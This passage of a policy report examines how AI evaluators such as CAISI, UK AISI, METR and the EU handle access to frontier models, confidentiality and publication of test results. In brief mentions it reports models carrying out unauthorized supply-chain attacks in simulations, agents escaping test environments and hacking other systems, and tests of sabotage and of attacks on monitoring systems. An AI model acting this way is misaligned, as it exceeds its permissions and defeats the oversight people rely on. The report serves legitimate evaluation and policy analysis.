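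These protections fit the government's own tests less well. The fourth exemption covers information an agency obtained from others, but CAISI itself wrote PortBench, its private software test. Findings combine both kinds of information, since a transcript contains the output of a company's model but the score is CAISI's work. Agencies once used another exemption to withhold internal material that would help people evade the rules, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Federal law also lets a government laboratory withhold some results of a cooperative research agreement for up to five years, but that would help only if CAISI's agreements with developers qualify.

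Classification is the strongest protection. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it. The NSA's hacking benchmark falls under this system. The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. If a model wrote out part of a working design during a test, the transcript could therefore be secret before any official had read it.

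The rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. This ban is hard to enforce from outside, because the people who might object can't see what officials classified.

### Whether an evaluator's files could reach a regulator

A developer also has to consider which parts of the government will see its material. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. There is no public evidence that CAISSI or any other evaluator has given the FTC anything.

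The FTC would probably not need CAISI's help to get its test results. If CAISI sends a company a report on the company's weak safeguards, an FTC subpoena to the company for documents about safeguards could cover that report. An access agreement can restrict what CAISI does with the report, but it probably cannot excuse the company from answering another agency's lawful demand.

A direct transfer to the Federal Trade Commission also looks possible. The Trade Secrets Act punishes disclosure without legal authority, but the Federal Trade Commission Act supplies some authority by requiring government departments to give the commission information about a company when the commission asks and the president directs them to. The word "use" in the executive order may be a developer's best protection, because a limit on use could keep test results out of an enforcement case even after another agency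 had seen them. Whether the framework contains such a limit is not public.

The material could be used for export controls without leaving the Commerce Department, which includes both CAISI and the office that restricted Anthropic's models in June.

Lawmakers and regulators have dealt with this problem in other fields. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, if a company voluntarily tells the government about weaknesses in a power grid, for example, nobody may use that submission against the company in a civil case without its written consent. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally may not use the reports to punish them unless they involve a crime or an accident.

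A similar rule for AI testing would make it safer for developers to be candid, but it might also let a company shield evidence of wrongdoing by handing it to a tester. The 2002 act limits that danger by protecting only the submission, so a regulator who finds the same facts in the company's own files can still use them.

### The dispute over publication in 2026

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story.

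The instruction came amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That worry is a sensible reason to withhold details of an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold a table of scores. Offices were also rivals, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda involved many agencies.

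Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on June 30. The letter appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He asked that officials let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would leave room for secret findings. He argued that CAISI's published work warns buyers about Chinese models and helps other researchers and the organizations that build benchmarks. He also supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work alongside CAISI.

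CAISI released its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, nine days after finishing it. Six days later, it released a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. Neither release settled who controlled publication. In the same week, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned.

In August the White House finished its framework for testing covered frontier models and decided not to publish it, so the rules are now secret as well as the results. Axios pointed out that the executive order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework. A White House official replied that the administration would not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

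Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini. Axios reported that even American allies would have to guess how the process worked. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

The official's answer is true, though incomplete. The order does not require publication, but the framework probably contains several kinds of material. A precise description of the threshold might help a developer keep a model just below it. The notice period, the confidentiality rules and the process for challenging a decision would be of little use to an attacker. The White House could publish those parts and keep the threshold secret.

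A plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House came in October. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI, Reuters reported, citing The Information.

In a November 8 story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press said that CAISSI officials were reporting informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who did not want to be named. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do such work. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions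 about CAISSI.

CAISI published two assessments in July and one of GLM-5.3 in September, so the same story went too far in saying the center had stopped publishing its research. The story also said Congress had started asking in August why publication had stopped. All three assessments were about Chinese models, as were CAISI's best-known reports from before June, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the pause has stopped.

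The published record fits two explanations. The administration could say that this pattern matches its security reason, because anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, so a report on one reveals little. Critics could say that the administration appears to be publicizing the flaws of foreign products while keeping quiet about those of domestic ones.

Reporting to the White House makes it easier to quietly delay an unwelcome finding, such as a serious flaw in a favored American company's model or evidence that China had caught up. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding.

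Federal statistical agencies reduce this risk by announcing in advance when they will publish figures such as the unemployment rate, so people notice if a figure doesn't appear on the day. CAISI could likewise promise to publish a comparison of American and Chinese models every six months, so that a missing one would draw press coverage.

### Checking a comparison without spoiling it

A comparison between countries persuades people only if someone they trust can check it. In May, CAISI estimated that China was eight months behind the United States, and a doubtful senator or a Chinese official had to take much of that estimate on faith. A full check would require the test questions, the American models in the versions CAISI tested, and the record of every answer. But publishing the questions would spoil the tests for future models, and giving out American models with their filters off would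 help criminals.

Evaluators can publish aggregate scores at little risk, because a score of, say, 44% on PortBench reveals nothing about the questions. But readers can only judge whether the figure is plausible by comparing it with public indexes such as Epoch AI's, and they would not see a mistake in the scoring.

Outside researchers can learn more if the evaluator releases part of the test. Suppose CAISI has 200 private tasks, reports that a Chinese open-weight model solved 60% of them, and publishes 50 chosen at random. A university runs the model on those 50. If CAISI's figure is right, the university should get about 60%, give or take 12 percentage points. It would probably notice an error of 20 points and miss an error of five. If CAISI also published its own result for each of the 50 tasks, the university could compare results task by task and notice much smaller errors. CAISI would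 have to replace the 50 published tasks with new ones.

Evaluators can publish more if they wait. Once a test is too easy for the best models, they can release all the questions and answers so that other researchers can check the old comparisons. Dangerous findings also become less dangerous over time. If Chinese open-weight models match an American model's hacking ability in about four months, criminals would learn little from a general account of that ability published after six months. But delayed results don't help an official who has to decide something now, and it is hard to tell a delay with no fixed end from suppression.

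#### Sealing a test

An evaluator can also prove that it did not change a test after seeing the results. Before testing, it publishes a hash of the question file, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from the file. Changing even one comma gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can work out the questions from the string. When the evaluator later releases the test, anyone can compute the hash again and check whether it matches the published one.

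CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance. It could have backed this up with little effort by publishing a hash of the list before testing. The hash would have shown that CAISI made the choice before it knew the scores, though not that the choice was fair.

The questions in a sealed test also have to stay secret while a model is taking it, which is difficult on a company's own equipment. In November 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, announced that it would be able to run some of its own tests on OpenAI's models, but on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Unless the two have agreed on some technical barrier, OpenAI could probably read the questions.

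### What outside auditors may publish

Another option is to let a few trusted outsiders see everything and tell the public what they conclude. Two developers began trying this in the autumn of 2026. Their agreements are with private organizations and don't involve comparing countries, but much more is known about their publication terms than about CAISSI's.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. METR's team would see the evidence and publish its conclusions about the risks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

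On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its team will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency".

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
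|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, with nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks, with a handful of models |
| What the company may have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
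| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How the removals affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

#### Redaction in practice

The first big test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and the reason for them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

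Even so, readers learned something they could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just under two in the private version, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a correction that an auditor could not have made from the public report alone.

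In a milder case earlier in the year, Anthropic showed METR the unredacted version of a report on whether the model Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR (2026) then judged the redactions by four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. Readers still could not see the missing text, but they knew that an outsider had read it and what the outsider thought of its removal.

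METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies. METR wrote a private report for each, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report. This method looks useful for national comparisons, because a general statement about American models need not reveal which company a fact came from. It works less well when few companies take part. If three take part and the report gives the best unreleased model's score, the two companies that scored lower each know that one of only two competitors achieved it.

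#### Objections to the private arrangements

OpenAI's terms drew the most criticism, partly because Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce wrote that the access it received was not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that the evaluators could not read the company's internal messages and that few seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

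The rules on conversations limit what evaluators can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo may not use what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule seems a fair safeguard against publishing gossip, but it could make it hard to report a problem that only employees know about.

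Transluce's disagreements with OpenAI go to the company's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted report. Escalating disputes this way is better than leaving them with the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation judges them.

Independence is also a problem at Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not hold shares in the company does not cover friendships.

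A government evaluator is less likely to have conflicts of interest over money, and probably over friendships, but it depends on the politicians who fund it. An auditor from outside both the government and the companies might therefore be useful for checking CAISI.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing can do much yet. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply, and the public would be relying on opaque expert judgment. This is a good argument about risk assessments like METR's, but it is weaker for capability comparisons, where most tasks have a right answer and two auditors with the same records should get the same score.

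Such an audit of CAISSI would also expose very little. To check the eight-month figure, an auditor would need the list of benchmarks and each model's result on each task, but not the models or their weights. The auditor could recompute the ratings, try other reasonable weightings of the domains, and publish how much the lag changes. Checking the scoring as well would mean reading the private questions and answers, which one or two people could do on CAISSI's premises.

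CAISI could adopt the easiest of the private terms without an auditor by stating in each report who reviewed it before release, whether they removed anything, and whether the main conclusion depends on what they removed. Readers of METR's November report know that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. The public does not know who read the GLM-5.2 report in the nine days between its completion and its release, or whether they changed anything.

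## How institutes in different countries share access and results

Another government that has tested the same models can check CAISI's published results without seeing CAISI's files. Britain is in the best position to do this, because UK AISI has tested leading American models before their release since early 2024. But UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

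### Britain's agreements with developers

The British government has published memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three are short, voluntary statements of intent that are not legally binding. They mostly cover public services, science and economic growth, and each has only a few sentences on UK AISI.

The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came first, in February. In it, Anthropic and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs UK AISI, agreed to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. It has no terms on testing or access, and neither does DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July. The OpenAI memorandum lists things the collaboration "may include", such as a new program for sharing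 technical information, so OpenAI could do none of them and still comply.

Only Google DeepMind promised access to its models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months from December 2025, gives UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It does not explain whom UK AISI has priority over, or whether access starts before release. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement in which the two sides promised to share data and publish together.

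None of the British texts mentions testing before release, model versions with fewer safeguards, or classified work, all of which NIST says its agreements allow for. They also don't cover notice periods or who may publish results. Although the public can read the British texts and not the American agreements, NIST's short announcement contains more information about testing than the British texts do.

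In practice, UK AISI gets much more access than the memorandums provide for. It tested an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 before release, and it runs hacking tests "with some safety filters disabled", according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The working terms are probably in other documents, since all three memorandums do not affect any binding agreements.

UK AISI lists its published tests on its blog. In April 2026 it tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. The institute also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and it tested frontier companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them. In September it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper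 with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Repeated testing also lets UK AISI measure the pace of progress. It estimates the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from not quite threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

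No 2026 entry on the blog focuses on a Google model, although Google DeepMind made the strongest written promise of access. UK AISI may have tested Google's models without publishing the results. Either way, a memorandum seems to be a poor predictor of what the public will learn.

### The American request to test first

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites an official who said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to a set of American organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports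 that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The administration then reversed the request, as the Telegraph reported on October 11 and The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report came out.

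Even a request to wait can prevent UK AISI from testing a model before release. If a company allows 30 days for government testing before a launch and the American agencies use all 30, UK AISI gets the model on the same day as customers. It can still check the American results then, so the delay does more harm to its safety work than to any comparison between countries.

A British law requiring companies to share their models would only partly solve this problem, because the American government could still use export controls. Those controls might apply even to Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, because the party to its memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

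### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed to develop tests together, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. By the end of that year their institutes had jointly tested a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The next joint model assessment on UK AISI's blog covers Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

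UK AISI and CAISI did not explain how they divided the work. CAISI had used one of the two tests, ExploitBench, on GLM-5.2 earlier that month. The other, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", belongs to UK AISI. Most likely, each institute ran the test it knew, and CAISI produced the overall hacking rating, which uses CAISI's method.

Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. On each task, a model earns credit for milestones toward a working attack on the Chrome browser, such as crashing the program or gaining control of its memory. The last milestone is running any code the attacker likes on the target machine.

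Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial progress, because it did not reach the last milestone on any task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that GLM-5.2 never reached the last milestone either.

In "The Last Ones", the model must complete 32 steps to take over a network of about 20 machines. It gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

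| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks completed to the last milestone | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models in earlier testing had done it in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. The ExploitBench result is firmer, because chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0 of 41 and 20 of 41.

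The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. As in CAISI's own July tests, the American models ran without their outside filters.

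GLM-5.2 is the only comparison model named in the text. The strongest American models are mentioned only as a group, and no lag is given in months, so readers can tell that Kimi K3 was well behind but not which older American model it matched.

Two institutes can test a model together by splitting the tasks or by both running the same ones. Splitting them made sense for Kimi K3, because the assessment came out a week after the model. But if only one team ran each test, neither institute checked the other's results. UK AISI planned to run its usual hacking tasks on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, which would have provided a partial check. Its blog had listed no results from those tasks by October 26.

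### What the international network has agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in late 2025.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot. In February 2025, a larger group tested models in several languages and on hacking, and that July it tested agents. The United States did not take part in the July exercise, and the researchers found no later exercise.

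The exercises served mainly to find problems with the methods. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has separate findings for nine languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the July exercise, in which Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and UK AISI led those on hacking. For the fraud and leak tests, the members ran two models as agents in nine languages and used two other models to judge what the agents did.

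The choice of judge can change a result. South Korea and Singapore jointly tested agents for data leaks and found that human reviewers agreed with the model judges on the general direction of the results but not on every case, according to BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*. Suppose two institutes have the same 100 transcripts. If one uses human reviewers who find leaks in 20, and the other uses a model judge that finds them in 12, they will report leak rates of 20% and 12% for the same behavior. In the July exercise, the human reviewers could see the model judges' verdicts, which saves time but may have made the two agree more often.

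Institutes can also disagree because they use different tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind overall. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was only five months older. In "The Last Ones", it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was seven months older. Token budgets probably don't explain much of this, because the Chinese models still matched the same American ones when UK AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used more tasks.

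In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement among the members. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. The members had not agreed on what information to withhold. Canada's institute later argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

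The network finished its first detailed guidance in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between scoring a model's answers and getting those answers. Evaluators comparing models should always score them the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

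Two institutes could both follow this guidance and still publish results that aren't comparable, if one used a standard prompt and the other tuned its prompts for each model. The guidance also leaves out attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of what they need to test agents. It therefore covers little of the work behind the Kimi K3 assessment or an estimate of the capability lag. The members plan to work on agents next.

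The American government strongly influences these methods even though it missed the last exercise. The guidance builds on a NIST draft, and NIST wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A Chinese official may be slow to accept a common method that started as an American one, even if it is unbiased.

### Testing in China

China is not a member of the network. Its most regular tests are run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy, which works with an industry body called the AI Industry Alliance to get companies to take part. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, companies would register their models for the 2026 round, CAICT would test them in June and July, and it would then issue certificates and publicize results.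 Developers can show the certificates to customers, which is probably a good reason to register.

In July 2025 CAICT published safety and security results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Ding found the tests intriguing but noted that most of the reported results were anonymous. A company choosing among the models could not have told which two were rated high risk.

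Other findings have the same weakness. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200%, or tripled, when testers tried to induce harmful output. It gave neither the model's name nor its starting rate, so a reader can't tell whether the rate rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the company Ant Group, which found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

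CAISI names the foreign models it criticizes, while CAICT mostly withholds the names of the domestic models it tests. Withholding names may make companies more willing to take part, but it makes the results nearly useless for checking CAISI's. None of the tests Ding describes compares Chinese models with American ones, so outsiders get no Chinese estimate of the lag between them.

#### The draft export controls of October 2026

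On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

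Under those terms, the American and British institutes could keep testing the Chinese models they have already downloaded and sending questions to models that run in China. The rules might affect tests of future models more. The institutes could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 while its weights were unreleased. If a developer needed a license to release a model's weights, this period of limited testing would last longer, and it would be permanent if officials refused the license.

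A Chinese developer might also need a license to give unreleased weights to a foreign institute, which would make it even less likely to volunteer for a program like NIST's AITE. The effect on foreign testers would therefore depend less on the wording of the rules than on how quickly and how often officials approved open releases. China had not published a final list by late October, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reported that exporters of the listed technologies already had to register in advance.

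### The European Union's legal powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. It therefore does not have to rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is obeying the law or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, while the British and American institutes depend on companies' voluntary cooperation.

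These powers are weaker before a model's release. The act applies to models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe. So when companies cooperate, UK AISI may see a new model before the Commission can demand access.

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters. The investigations may test the limits of the law. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption for research covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October.

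The Commission's AI Office also has some technical experience. It was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in the network's July 2025 exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But its legal task is to check whether companies comply with the act, which doesn't require it to rank countries. A company that hands over a model under threat of a fine is also unlikely to volunteer much else.

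### Countries without a frontier developer

Officials in a country that builds no frontier models need to know which foreign models people there can use, how well those models work in local conditions, and how soon attackers will have access to dangerous abilities. CAISI's measure of lag doesn't apply to such a country.

Australia has tried to learn about new AI capabilities and risks mainly through agreements. Under a memorandum the Australian Government (2026) published in April, Anthropic will hold technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute on these subjects. The memorandum has no legal effect and promises no access to models. In May, Australia signed another memorandum with Britain. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information about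 new capabilities, risks and testing methods, and to do research together. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time.

Britain publishes many of its results, so the agreement is most valuable if it gives Australian officials warnings that the public does not get. Whether it can probably depends on Britain's terms with the developers. Britain's access can also fail, as it did in September, when an Australian official relying on UK AISI for an early view of Mythos 5.1 would have had to wait too.

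That episode also shows why test scores are an incomplete measure of such a country's position. While Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, an Australian bank had to defend itself with an older model than some American banks could use. Officials can measure this lag by comparing a model's release dates in the two countries.

Australia could also test more models itself. It took part in the network's July 2025 exercise, described in the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Chinese open-weight models and UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, are free to download, and the computing is fairly cheap. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at "The Last Ones" costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so ten attempts with each would cost less than $500. Skilled staff and a realistic simulated network are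 much harder to get.

For many countries, the most useful tests are in their own languages, which American and Chinese evaluators have less reason to cover. Singapore and Japan have published joint work on whether safeguards still work in languages other than English, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. A country could use results from tests in its own language to estimate how many months performance in that language lags behind English. If the best available model solves 80% of a set of tasks in English and 68% in Kiswahili, and the Kiswahili score keeps rising by two points a month, Kiswahili speakers will wait about six months for the performance that English speakers have now. Kenya could make that estimate without a developer of its own or access to unreleased models.
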